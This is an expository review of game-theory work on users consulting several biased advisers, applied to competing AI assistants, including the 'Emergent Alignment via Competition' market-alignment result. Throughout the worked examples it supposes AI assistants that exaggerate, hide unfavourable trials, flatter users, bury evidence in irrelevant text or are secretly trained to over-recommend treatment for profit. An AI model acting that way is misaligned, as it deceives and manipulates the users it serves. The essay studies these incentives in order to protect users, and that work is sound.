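The patient needs to know the directions of the biases but not their sizes, unless she is wrong about a direction. Suppose the hospital's assistant wants 40 more treatment sessions and only 32 more classes, but she thinks it wants 40 more of each. She still asks it how much of the total should be treatment. It now gains from swapping a class for a treatment session, and if the clinic's assistant is truthful, it does best by overstating the treatment by four sessions, half the difference between 40 and 32. If its bias were ten times larger in the same direction, it would overstate by 40.

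Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study a user who knows only a range of directions in which her advisers may be biased, and not how large the biases are. Suppose a patient knows only that neither assistant wants her to have less of anything than is best for her. She can ask each for a complete plan, then book the lower of the two numbers of treatment sessions and the lower of the two numbers of classes.

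Meyer and colleagues call this the min rule. It extends the rule of believing the lower number to several dimensions and keeps the assistants honest for the same reason. It is also gentle, because two plans that are close together lead to a decision close to both. Meyer and colleagues show that if any equilibrium reveals everything despite this uncertainty, a gentle one does too, apart from some technical exceptions. This does not contradict the negative result for smooth edges, because in a bounded set a common worst point has to be a corner.

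Whether the min rule works depends on which plans are available. Suppose the clinic takes only patients who book at least 40 sessions and classes in total. One assistant recommends 12 sessions and 28 classes, and the other recommends 16 and 24. The min rule picks the lower numbers, 12 and 24, but she can't book them because they total only 36. She has to cut treatment to deter an assistant that might want more of it, and cut classes to deter one that might want more of those, but the 40-booking requirement stops her from cutting both. By Meyer and colleagues' test, no other rule would give full revelation either.

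Their notion of robustness is also limited because it assumes that nobody expects mistakes, so the advisers don't allow for them when choosing what to say. When advisers did allow for mistakes on a question about a single number, the rule failed.

### When both biases lie on one line

Battaglini's construction fails if the two biases lie on the same line, whether they point the same way or opposite ways. If the hospital stopped paying a commission on classes, both assistants would be honest about the classes but still not about the treatment. The patient would again have biased advice about a single number. Two flattering assistants leave her in much the same position, because both slant their advice toward what she already believes.

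In theory, even a slight difference in direction is enough, but it makes the answer very sensitive to errors. Suppose the hospital's assistant cares ten times as much about an extra treatment session as about an extra class. The patient then has to ask the clinic's assistant to multiply the number of treatment sessions by ten and add the number of classes. For 12 sessions and 28 classes, the total is 148. If the clinic's assistant honestly misjudges the treatment as 13 sessions, it reports 158. The hospital's assistant has told her 12 sessions, so she subtracts 120 and books 38 classes instead of 28.

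Errors in the experts' information matter even when their biases point in well-separated directions. Battaglini's equilibrium survives if each expert has a small chance of observing a random state unrelated to the true one. But Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, finds that full revelation is never possible when the experts' information is noisy. To keep the experts truthful, the user has to limit how much of each expert's information they combine to average out the noise. The resulting loss shrinks toward zero as the information becomes more precise. It also shrinks toward zero as the number of experts grows, even if they all have large and similar biases.

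Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, get close to full revelation even when there is only one number to find, by artificially splitting the question in two. In the original choice of 0 to 40 treatment sessions, if each assistant has a bias of one session in either direction, the scale can be divided into 100 cells of 0.4 sessions, each labelled with a pair of numbers from 1 to 10. The first ten cells are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10). The next ten are (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (10, 1), and the pattern continues. One assistant reports the first number of the correct label and the other reports the second.

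Either number alone is almost useless, but together they place the answer within 0.2 sessions of the middle of a cell. If the correct label is (3, 3) and the first assistant reports 2 instead of 3, the patient goes to the cell labeled (2, 3), nine cells away. Any lie by one assistant moves her decision by at least 3.6 sessions, too far to benefit an assistant that wants to move it by only one session.

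Ambrus and Lu show that, on a long enough scale, this method also withstands a small chance that an expert observes something unrelated to the truth. It can break down if every estimate is slightly off. An assistant whose estimate is near the edge of a cell can't tell which cell the other will report, so it starts to second-guess what to report, and this can spread to estimates far from the edge. They propose either an impartial mediator who receives the reports privately or, under stricter assumptions, a second round of talk. Two assistants reading the same medical notes would probably reach slightly different estimates, so the patient should be more concerned with the case where every estimate is slightly off.

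### Splitting an ordinary question

An ordinary question, such as "How should I treat my back pain?", invites each assistant to recommend a whole plan. To use Battaglini's construction, the patient would first have to break the decision into quantities and find out how each quantity affects each maker's profit. She would then ask each assistant for a total of the quantities, weighted by their effect on the other maker's profit. If the hospital gained twice as much from a treatment session as from a class, she would ask the clinic's assistant for twice the number of sessions plus the number of classes.

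Each assistant also has to know which way the other is biased and how she will use its own answer. If the clinic's assistant thought it was her only source, it would inflate the total, expecting a higher one to bring more treatment as well as more classes. She doesn't need to commit herself to the rule, because following it is her best choice if both assistants answer truthfully.

She should also keep the conversations separate. If the hospital's assistant could see the clinic's answer before giving its own, the clinic's assistant in the original example would claim that she needs 80 sessions and classes altogether instead of 40. The hospital's assistant would then recommend 32 treatment sessions instead of 12. She would book 32 sessions and 48 classes, which both assistants prefer to what she would book if they told the truth. Battaglini shows that experts who speak in turn can still reveal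 everything if their biases are at right angles, for example if one assistant gains only from treatment and the other only from classes.

She could instead let both assistants recommend whole plans and use only part of each. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, describe an equilibrium of this kind, in which the experts exaggerate in predictable directions and the user corrects for it. The clinic's assistant might recommend 20 sessions and 20 classes, which gets the total right, while the hospital's assistant might recommend 12 sessions and 50 classes, which gets the treatment right. She would take the total of 40 from the clinic's plan and the 12 sessions from the hospital's, and book 12 sessions and 28 classes. Participants in Vespa and Wilson's experiment handled conflicting recommendations in a more natural way, comparing the two treatment numbers and then,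 separately, the two class numbers. But the number of classes she needs appears in neither plan, and she can find it only by subtracting the hospital's treatment number from the clinic's total.

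## Does rivalry work better when advisers can prove or commit to what they reveal?

So far, the assistants could claim anything, and the patient could check one only against what the other said. She may be better off under verifiable disclosure, where nobody can fake evidence, or under Bayesian persuasion, where each maker sets its assistant's answering rule in advance.

### Evidence that an adviser can hide but not fake

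Suppose the clinic's assistant holds trial results and medical notes that establish the right number of sessions. It can show the patient all, some or none of this evidence, but can't alter it. If the right number is 16, the assistant can prove that the number is exactly 16 or at least 12, but not that it is 20.

A skeptical patient doesn't need a second assistant. She books the lowest number of sessions consistent with what the clinic's assistant has proved. If it proves she needs at least 12, she books 12, and if it proves nothing, she books none. The assistant is biased toward more than 16 sessions, but 16 is the most it can get her to book, so it proves 16, however large its bias is. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the question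 and about the advisers' preferences.

Competition matters more for a trusting patient, who takes whatever she sees at face value. Suppose the clinic's assistant wants her to book four more sessions than she needs, and an insurer's assistant wants four fewer. If she needs 16, they want 20 and 12. If the favorable trials she has seen would lead her to book 18, the insurer's assistant shows her the rest of the evidence, because it prefers 16 to 18. If she were about to book 14, the clinic's assistant would do the same. An error in either direction gives one of them a reason to prove the truth, and she only has to recognize the proof when she sees it.

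Milgrom and Roberts's general result is that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some adviser wants that state known. This rules out babbling, which is always an equilibrium under cheap talk. But two assistants that both earn commission from clinics wouldn't help the trusting patient. If she needs 16 sessions and is about to book 17, both prefer 17, so neither corrects her. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or ill-informed decision-maker, although sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for skepticism.

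All of this depends on evidence that can't be faked. If the clinic's assistant could invent a trial supporting 20 sessions and the insurer's assistant could invent one supporting 12, she would again be comparing unsupported claims.

The patient also has to know that the assistants have evidence to show. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisers who sometimes have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose a treatment is as likely to work as not, and the clinic's assistant has evidence with probability 3/4. That evidence is equally likely to put the chance of success anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant wants the patient to be as optimistic as possible, so it shows any evidence that puts the chance above 1/3 and hides the rest. When it shows nothing, it is as likely to be hiding evidence as to have none. Her estimate is then 1/3, halfway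 between the 1/2 she started with and the 1/6 that hidden evidence would indicate on average.

Adding a second assistant with its own evidence doesn't change what the clinic's assistant hides, whichever way the second one is biased. The patient gets the second assistant's evidence, but the clinic's assistant still does best by making her as optimistic as it can before she hears anything else.

This changes if showing evidence hurts the maker, perhaps because competitors would learn from it too. A second source can then lead the clinic's assistant to hide more. Suppose showing evidence does the maker as much harm as a 15-point fall in the patient's estimate. With no rival, the assistant hides anything below 50%, and her estimate after silence is 35%. If its evidence supports an estimate of 50%, silence leaves her too pessimistic, but a second source would on average move her estimate back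 up toward 50% without the assistant having to show anything. If that source has an even chance of settling the question, the assistant hides anything below about 70%. Kartik and colleagues show that the patient can end up worse off for having consulted a second adviser, even one with the opposite bias.

The effect reverses if hiding evidence is what costs money. In 2015 US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An adviser who risks such a penalty hides evidence only if silence leaves the user with too favorable a view. A rival's evidence will tend to correct that view, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Each additional adviser therefore makes the others more open, and the user always benefits.

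### Committing to a rule in advance

Suppose now that patients are deciding only whether to have the treatment. It helps 25 in every 100, and each patient accepts it if she thinks it has at least an even chance of helping her. The clinic wants to treat as many patients as possible. It can commit its assistant to the rule mentioned earlier, which recommends treatment to the 25 patients it would help and to a third of the other 75. The assistant then recommends treatment to 50 patients, and all of them accept because half of them will benefit.

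Telling the truth would have brought the clinic only 25 patients. The patients gain nothing from the advice. Without it they would have refused, and accepting on even odds is no better for them than refusing.

An insurer that wants as few treatments as possible can undo this rule by revealing more. If its assistant identifies just one of the 25 patients whom the treatment would help, the chance that it would help any of the other 49 falls to 24 in 49, and they refuse. The clinic's assistant can respond by identifying one patient whom the treatment wouldn't help, which brings the chance for the remaining 48 back to a half. As long as anything is hidden, one of the two gains by revealing more. They stop only when every patient knows whether the treatment would help her.

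Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, trace such results to the fact that an adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't take any of it away. They also show that advisers with exactly opposed interests reveal everything, provided their payoffs don't rise or fall in proportion to the user's belief.

Two clinics with the same interest would both be content with the rule that treats 50 patients, so the second clinic's assistant need not reveal more. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, because if both assistants reveal everything, neither can hide the information by going silent. But both clinics prefer the less informative equilibrium, so Gentzkow and Kamenica often judge competition by the least informative equilibrium.

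### Two drug companies that stay silent

Competition can also reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for each consumer, independently of the other. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug seems more likely to work well for them. The other half are cautious and buy that drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company either says nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its drug would work well for her. The table shows the share of consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

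| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies say nothing, their drugs look the same. The cautious half of consumers buy neither, and the other half split evenly, so each company sells to a quarter of consumers.

If only company 2 reveals, 20% of consumers learn that its drug works for them, and all of them buy it. The other 80% learn that it doesn't. The cautious ones buy nothing, but the rest, who make up 40% of all consumers, buy from company 1, because a 20% chance that its drug works is better than none.

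Suppose both companies reveal. Company 1's drug is the only one that works for 16% of consumers, and they all buy it. Both drugs work for another 4%, and company 1 gets half of them. Neither drug works for 64%. Half of these consumers are cautious and buy nothing, and the rest split evenly between the companies, which gives company 1 another 16%. In total, company 1 sells to 16 + 2 + 16 = 34% of consumers.

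Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Its sales are 0.25 instead of 0.20 if the rival is silent, and 0.40 instead of 0.34 if the rival reveals. Both therefore stay silent, and only 10% of consumers end up with a drug that works well for them. If the companies colluded to maximize their total sales, both would reveal, and 36% of consumers would end up with such a drug.

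The result reverses once each company can also report on its rival's drug. If both companies start out silent, company 1 can raise its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by revealing how well company 2's drug works. That leaves company 2 with 0.20, so it gains by revealing how well company 1's drug works, which brings both shares to 0.34. Neither company would then withdraw its report on the other, because its share would fall to 0.20.

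### When one adviser could reveal as much as all of them

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a situation *Blackwell-connected*, after the statistician David Blackwell, if each adviser, whatever the others have revealed, can add just enough information to bring the total to any higher level that the group could reach. This implies that any single adviser could reveal as much as all the advisers together. The drug market does not meet this condition when companies can report only on their own products.

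Their theorem compares competition with collusion, in which the advisers maximize their combined payoff by jointly choosing what to reveal. If the situation is Blackwell-connected, colluding advisers never reveal more than competing ones, whatever their goals. Otherwise, colluding advisers reveal more for at least one set of goals.

Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the argument in a set of slides, using a game in which only the total number of facts revealed matters. Suppose advisers would reveal ten facts if they colluded but only six when they compete. Their combined payoff is higher with ten, so at least one of them must prefer ten to six. That adviser could reveal the other four facts alone, so revealing six was not an equilibrium.

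The theorem doesn't guarantee that the user does better, because competing advisers might reveal facts that are less relevant to her decision than the ones they would reveal if they colluded. The theorem also compares competition with collusion rather than with the best single adviser. A further result comes closer to the comparison with a single adviser. If the situation is Blackwell-connected and all advisers have access to the same information, adding an adviser can't make the least informative equilibrium less informative.

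The theorem does not hold if producing information takes money or effort. Even advisers who all want the truth known may then each leave the work to somebody else. It can also fail if they speak in turn, because an adviser may hold back a helpful fact that would provoke others into revealing something worse for it. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out the others with useless messages, so the worst an adviser can do is say nothing. Finally, they consider only advisers who don't randomize. If its rivals randomize, an adviser can't predict how much they will reveal, so it can't add exactly the right amount of information.

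Most models with several advisers also assume that all of them see the same truth. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) drops this assumption and gives conditions under which the user can still do as well as possible.

Another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples shows how competition for an audience can leave readers with less information. Two news outlets can each publish a story immediately or check it first. Good reporters check faster, so checking reveals how good an outlet's reporters are. Only one outlet in four has good reporters, and readers later choose the outlet they think is better. If only one outlet checks, then three times out of four it reveals that its reporters aren't good, and readers choose its rival. If both outlets care only a little about accuracy, they both publish immediately, though they would be better off if both checked.

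### Advisers who want to be picked

The drug companies stay silent partly because they must reveal everything or nothing. Suppose company 2 says nothing, and consumers give its drug a 20% chance of working for them. If company 1 can release partial results, it can identify a few people for whom its drug won't work. Everyone else then gives company 1's drug a slightly better than 20% chance, and company 1 wins nearly all the consumers who always buy.

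Au and Kawai (2020) study this kind of contest in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*. Rivals who start out alike each choose how much to disclose about the quality of their own proposal, and only the one the user picks gets anything. The paper shows that each rival discloses more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. The table shows a simple case in which each proposal has a 20% chance of being good and the user picks the one that looks best.

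| Number of rivals | Chance that she picks a good one | Chance if all disclosed everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 49% |
| 5 | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 87% | 89% |

With two rivals, the person choosing gets less than half of the improvement over a random pick that full disclosure would bring, and with ten she gets nearly all of it. These results require the rivals to be alike. *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2024) finds that an equilibrium may not exist when they differ at the outset.

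In the model in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), two rival advisers are enough to produce full disclosure. The advisers care about the user's decision, and each commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The user sees both rules, picks one adviser and hears only from that one.

In the main example, a policy is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and a policymaker can consult experts about it. Each expert has a small chance, say 10%, of sharing her interest, and otherwise wants the policy adopted whatever its effects. A single expert will reveal that the policy is harmful only if he shares her interest, so she decides correctly 55% of the time. With two experts to choose from, she always decides correctly.

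This happens because each expert can win her over by offering to reveal more than the other. Suppose she is about to pick expert A, whose rule sometimes fails to warn her about a harmful policy. Expert B can commit to a rule that gives her the same information as A's and, if B turns out to share her interest, sometimes warns her where A's would not. She now prefers B. He gains as well, because the extra warnings come only when he too wants the policy stopped. Expert A can then improve on B's rule in the same way, and this can continue until the chosen rule hides nothing. If B had no chance of sharing her interest, any extra warning would hurt him, and both experts could go on recommending every policy.

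She may do worse by listening to both experts. They then don't have to compete for her attention, and in one equilibrium each keeps the rule he would use if he were the only expert. She finds out about a harmful policy only if at least one expert shares her interest, so she decides correctly about 60% of the time. A user who can see the advisers' rules would do better to choose one adviser than to consult both.

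### Which model fits an AI assistant?

Collina and colleagues assume that AI providers commit in advance to a rule for how their models answer. A company comes closer to this kind of commitment than any human adviser could, because it can't rewrite a released model's answering rule for one patient after seeing her notes.

But users also have to know the rule. Suppose patients believe that the clinic's assistant follows the rule that recommends treatment to 50 in 100, and they accept its recommendations. If they can't see the rule, the clinic can train the assistant to recommend treatment to all 100, and all 100 will accept. Patients who understand this incentive will ignore the recommendation, so the result is the same as under cheap talk, even though the clinic fixed its rule in advance. Likewise, expert B couldn't attract the policymaker with a more informative rule if the policymaker couldn't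 tell it from A's.

Outsiders can learn something about the rule by testing it. A researcher could give the same assistant a thousand invented patients, which nobody could do with a doctor, and count how often it recommends treatment to those who don't need it. The simulated receiver in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment learned to correct for each model's way of reporting. But published tests help the patient only if she hears about them, they cover questions like hers, and the maker hasn't changed the model since.

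Some of what an assistant tells the user is closer to verifiable disclosure. If it cites a trial and the user can open the paper, she can check that the trial exists and what it found, but not whether the assistant left out a less favorable one. Checkable claims can partly make up for the lack of commitment. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studies an adviser who gathers information out of the user's sight and has limited ability to misreport it. He finds that making the adviser's claims more verifiable is similar to giving the adviser more power to commit.

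A rival assistant could find the missing trial if the patient pasted the clinic's answer into the insurer's assistant and asked what was left out, much as the drug companies could report on each other's products. If both assistants can search the same published research, they are close to Blackwell-connected on that evidence, but not on what only one maker knows, such as the commission it earns or the results of its own internal tests. Reading also takes the patient time and effort, and an assistant can bury an inconvenient trial under pages of accurate but irrelevant text. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model rules out this kind of burying.

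Makers could narrow the gap by publishing their assistants' rules in a form outsiders can check, but competition may give them a reason not to. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a regulator who can consult one of two lobbyists about restrictions on electronic cigarettes. If the lobbyists commit to rules the regulator can see, she always decides correctly, and each lobbyist gets the decision he wants 40% of the time. Without commitment, they may tell her nothing. If they do, she decides correctly only half the time, and each lobbyist gets the decision he wants 50% of the time.

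## Could several misaligned AI assistants serve a user as well as one aligned one?

Suppose AI companies did publish their assistants' rules and users understood them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth, Emily Ryu and Mirah Shi, 2025, revised February 2026) gives a condition under which competition would then serve a user almost perfectly. The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to hers, which can be true even if no single company shares her goals.

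### The game and the condition

The providers first commit to conversation rules without seeing each other's choices. A conversation rule fixes how an assistant responds to anything a user might say, and it represents a trained model together with its safety filters and refusal policy. The user sees all the rules and plans how she will question the assistants before her case arises. She then observes some of the facts, such as her symptoms, and the assistants observe others, such as the trial evidence. She talks to each assistant privately for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. Her payoff and the providers' payoffs depend only on her decision and the state.

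Write u(a, s) for her payoff from decision a in state s, and Uᵢ(a, s) for provider i's payoff, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *Market alignment* holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, s) + … + wₖUₖ(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε

for every decision and every state. The constant is harmless because a provider that earns a fixed sum whatever she does has no reason to steer her. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average.

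Opposing biases can meet this condition exactly. Suppose the clinic wants the back-pain patient to book four sessions too many and the insurer wants one too few. If the insurer gets four times the clinic's weight, the biases cancel. With squared losses, the weighted average of their payoffs then differs from the patient's payoff only by a constant, so ε is zero. If both wanted too many sessions, no weights could cancel the biases, because weights can't be negative.

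The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two assistants in Battaglini's construction don't meet it, because both want the patient to get more treatment, yet in one equilibrium the patient learns everything from them.

### The proof

The paper's first theorem assumes that the user is fully rational and that a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best decision all the available facts support. Let V be her expected payoff with that assistant, and v her expected payoff in some equilibrium among the misaligned providers.

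1. Suppose provider i switched to the rule that the aligned assistant would use. She could ignore all the others, so she would get at least V.
2. It makes no difference which provider switches. In each case she learns her best decision and takes it, so the same decisions follow in the same states.
3. No provider gains by switching, because the providers are in equilibrium. Provider i's expected payoff after its own switch is therefore no higher than before.
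4. Multiply each provider's inequality by its weight and add them up. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is no higher after a switch than before.
5. By market alignment, that average is at least V − c − ε after a switch, and at most v − c + ε before it.

Steps 4 and 5 together give V − c − ε ≤ v − c + ε, or

v ≥ V − 2ε

In every equilibrium, the user's loss compared with having an aligned assistant is at most twice the alignment error. The earlier models had no such guarantee, since cheap talk always allows babbling and two clinics with the same interest can settle on an uninformative rule. Under market alignment, the providers can't all gain much from keeping her ignorant, because a weighted average of their interests nearly matches hers.

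The providers have to expect the user to consult their rivals. The paper illustrates this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defense lawyer in a setting where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defense lawyer only from acquittals, though each gains more when the verdict is correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so market alignment holds exactly.

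Suppose two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor and a defense lawyer each think they are the judge's only source. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defense lawyer identifies half of the guilty defendants and presents everyone else as innocent. Only half of the people he presents as innocent really are, but the judge acquits them all because she acquits when the odds are even. Although she hears both sides, she decides correctly two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. A prosecutor who knew what the defense was doing would expose the remaining guilty defendants. Likewise, a patient who compares two AI assistants may gain nothing if their makers designed them for people who use only one.

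### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that don't

The paper's motivating example is a doctor who uses medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant's objective includes good treatment but favors its sponsor's drug. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the biases cancel, though not completely if the patient can also take no drug.

Suppose each of k providers receives the patient's payoff u, plus a bonus L if she takes its drug. With equal weights, the average is u + L/k if she takes any drug and u if she takes none. Setting c to −L/(2k) leaves an alignment error of L/(2k) in both cases. If every provider instead earns L whichever drug she takes, the average is u + L with a drug and u without one, and the error is L/2 however many providers there are. The table shows the most she could lose, 2ε, when L is 0.2.

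| Providers | Each profits from its own drug | All profit from any drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column also applies to flattery. If every provider gains L when the user chooses the answer she already leans toward, the error is again L/2, and adding providers with the same incentive doesn't reduce it.

Adding providers can make the assistants more honest, as a small example shows. The patient can take one of k equally good painkillers or none, and each provider earns a bonus of 0.2 if she takes its brand. In half of all cases a painkiller makes her 0.3 better off, and in the other half it makes her 0.08 worse off. If the assistants tell her nothing, she takes a brand at random, because a painkiller makes her 0.11 better off on average. With two providers, each expects a bonus of 0.1 when she takes a painkiller.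 That outweighs the 0.08 harm to her in the bad cases, so neither warns her. With three providers, the expected bonus falls to 0.067, and each would rather warn her. If every provider earned 0.2 from any brand, none would ever warn her, and she would be 0.04 worse off on average than if she were warned.

All this assumes that, apart from the bonus, the providers care about her health as much as she does. If they cared only about sales, the bonuses might still cancel out, but the average would contain nothing resembling her goal. If they gave her health a tenth of the weight she gives it, she would need ten times as many providers for the same guarantee.

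### What a single misaligned assistant would leave her with

With only one provider, no rival will warn the user. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much she could still learn. In their model, she answers n yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of six treatments would help her, and scores a point for each correct answer. A single assistant knows all the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. It commits to a rule for what to tell her, which she knows.

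If she would expect to score R₀ without advice, she can expect at most (n + R₀)/2 with it, so the assistant closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. She can always score at least n/2 on her own, so her score rises by at most 50%.

The proof relies on a strategy that is always available to the assistant: describing two patients, the real one and one drawn at random from all possible patients, without saying which is which. If either patient's answer to a question is yes, the real patient's answer is at least as likely to be yes as no, so the user says yes. The assistant's preferred rule must produce at least as many yeses as this strategy does, and the user loses a point for each yes that should have been a no.

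If the answers to the questions are independent, the user gains nothing from the assistant. Each question is then like the clinic example, where the rule treats 50 patients though only 25 would benefit. When the answers are related, the assistant can't always inflate one without revealing something about the others. In an example with six questions, Yachbes and Tardos find that her expected score can rise from 3.1 to 3.9; with an aligned assistant, it would be 6.

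### Users who choose noisily and users who pick one assistant

The second step of the proof breaks down if even an aligned assistant would leave her with slightly wrong estimates. If she thinks two treatments are almost equally good, which one she ranks higher might depend on which provider had switched to the aligned rule. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* deals with this by having her pick option a with probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where μₐ is her estimate of that option's value and λ measures how strongly she favors better options. A tiny change in her estimates then changes her choice probabilities only slightly. She also tells every assistant her honest estimates in each round.

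With m options, the randomness lowers her payoff by at most log(m)/λ. Raising λ reduces this loss but makes her choices more sensitive to errors in her estimates. The theorem also requires that her information and the assistants' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable. Under these conditions, she again gets close to the best possible payoff in every equilibrium.

The guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two options, the paper's formula requires more than 10¹⁹ rounds before the loss from noise and estimation errors is guaranteed to be less than half the payoff scale. Actual conversations could do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

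The third theorem is about a user who tests all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, much as an employer might try several products before signing a contract. The providers she rejects still care what she does. If she were getting less than V − 2ε, any provider could win her over by adopting the aligned rule, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. The rest of the proof then works as before, so her loss is at most 2ε. This time the bound doesn't depend on how much an aligned assistant could tell her. It also doesn't require any provider to share her interest, whereas Gradwohl and colleagues' policymaker, who also picked one expert, could count on the truth only because each expert might share hers.

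### Do the goals of language models average out?

The guarantees weaken as ε grows. One argument for expecting a small ε is that developers may all aim at the user's goal but miss it in random directions, so their errors cancel out. By the paper's formula, with ten possible decisions and ten possible states, getting ε down to 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 1,660 providers whose errors are independent. Far fewer companies train leading models, and they use similar training data.

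The number can be much lower if the weights are well chosen instead of equal. In one test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, in the role of an everyday person who relies on gut feeling. These scores represented the user's goal. GPT-4.1 then rephrased the prompt 100 times, and each version's scores represented a different provider's goal. In a second test, on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, the user's goal was each film's average human rating, and the providers' goals came from 100 versions of an "average viewer" prompt.

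With all 100 providers, the best weighted average had 52% less squared error than the best single provider on ETHICS and 71% less on MovieLens. A plain average did worse than the best single provider on MovieLens, which suggests that the models' errors there were mostly in the same direction, so equal weighting did not cancel them out. More varied prompts, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, gave similar results.

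The third test used OpinionQA, which combines answers to American opinion surveys with the answers of nine language models. Each user was a real respondent. A suitably weighted combination of the models matched respondents better than any single model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

A single provider is a weighted average with all the weight on itself, so the best average must do at least as well as any single provider on the data used to choose the weights. The researchers therefore measured the errors on questions they had held back. A bigger weakness is that they measured average errors, while the theorem needs the largest error over all decisions and states to be small. The tests show that different opinions can average out to a user's own, but they are weak evidence about advisers who earn commissions, because none of these models had anything to sell.

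The researchers also computed equilibria for the version in which the user picks one assistant, using three small games with invented or film-based payoffs and up to six providers. In the film game, each provider had the tastes of fans of one genre. The providers took turns offering the user a better rule whenever this would win her over and raise their own payoff, until none could gain. She never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and usually did better. In a few cases the worst equilibrium gave her exactly the guaranteed amount, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Adding a second provider improved her outcome greatly in most cases.

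### Different users, different answers

A real assistant serves many users who want different things. Collina and colleagues extend the theory to this case and find that the result depends on whether providers can tailor their rules to each user. Their counterexample, in round numbers, has two patients, Ann and Beth. The same one of 20 treatments is right for both. Each patient gets 1 from the right treatment, 0.1 from no treatment and 0 from a wrong one. Provider 1 earns 1 if Ann gets the right treatment and 2 if Beth gets no treatment. Provider 2 earns 1 if Beth gets the right treatment and 2 if Ann gets no treatment.

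If neither assistant reveals anything, a blind guess is worth only 0.05 to a patient, so both patients go without treatment and each provider earns 2. Suppose each provider must use the same rule for both patients. If provider 1 tells Ann which treatment is right, it tells Beth too, and its earnings drop to 1. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each patient gets a tenth of what she could have had.

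With personalized rules, provider 1 can tell only Ann the right treatment and raise its earnings from 2 to 3. Provider 2 has the same reason to tell Beth. Both patients then learn the right treatment, and each provider earns only 1. Collina and colleagues compare this to the classic result that firms able to charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

The general theorem requires each provider's payoff to split into separate parts, one for each user. For every user, some weighted combination of the parts that concern her must come close to her own goal. Each user then does nearly as well as she would with an assistant that was aligned with her but knew only what the relevant providers all know. The result still holds if some providers or new users fail the condition.

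When everyone gets the same rule, a stronger condition must hold, in which each relevant provider's payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. Even then, one new user with different tastes can ruin the outcome for the others. Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The error was 30 to 40% larger for the stronger condition. Some groups were consistently harder to match than others, and among the political groups, the hardest were people who described themselves as very conservative.

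Personalization doesn't solve the problem of flattery. If every provider gains when Ann hears what she already believes, the parts of their payoffs that concern her are all biased in the same direction, so no weighting of them can cancel the bias.

### Providers that earn money when she picks them

The providers in these models care about what the user does and not about revenue. Revenue would help a user who could measure exactly how well each assistant served her. Suppose each provider also earned a small fee if she picked it. As long as she was getting less than an aligned assistant would give her, a provider she hadn't picked could offer a slightly better rule and win the fee while giving up almost nothing. Providers would keep improving their offers until she got the aligned rule, even if they all had the same bias.

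Real users have to judge assistants by experience. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose AI agent collects recommendations from competing platforms. A platform earns more when the user picks its item and when the item is good for her, but it can exaggerate how good the item is. The agent learns an item's true value only if she consumes it. If the agent takes every claim at face value, there is an equilibrium in which all platforms claim a perfect match and she chooses at random.

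The agent can protect her by recording how much each platform has exaggerated and discounting its future claims. But it needs experience with each platform, so the number of choices she must make before she is guaranteed to benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose she has been using one platform whose items are worth 0.6 to her, and she starts choosing among 20 platforms, including the old one. One new platform offers items worth 1, the other 18 offer items worth nothing, and every platform claims 1. Her first ten choices are worth at most 0.16 on average.

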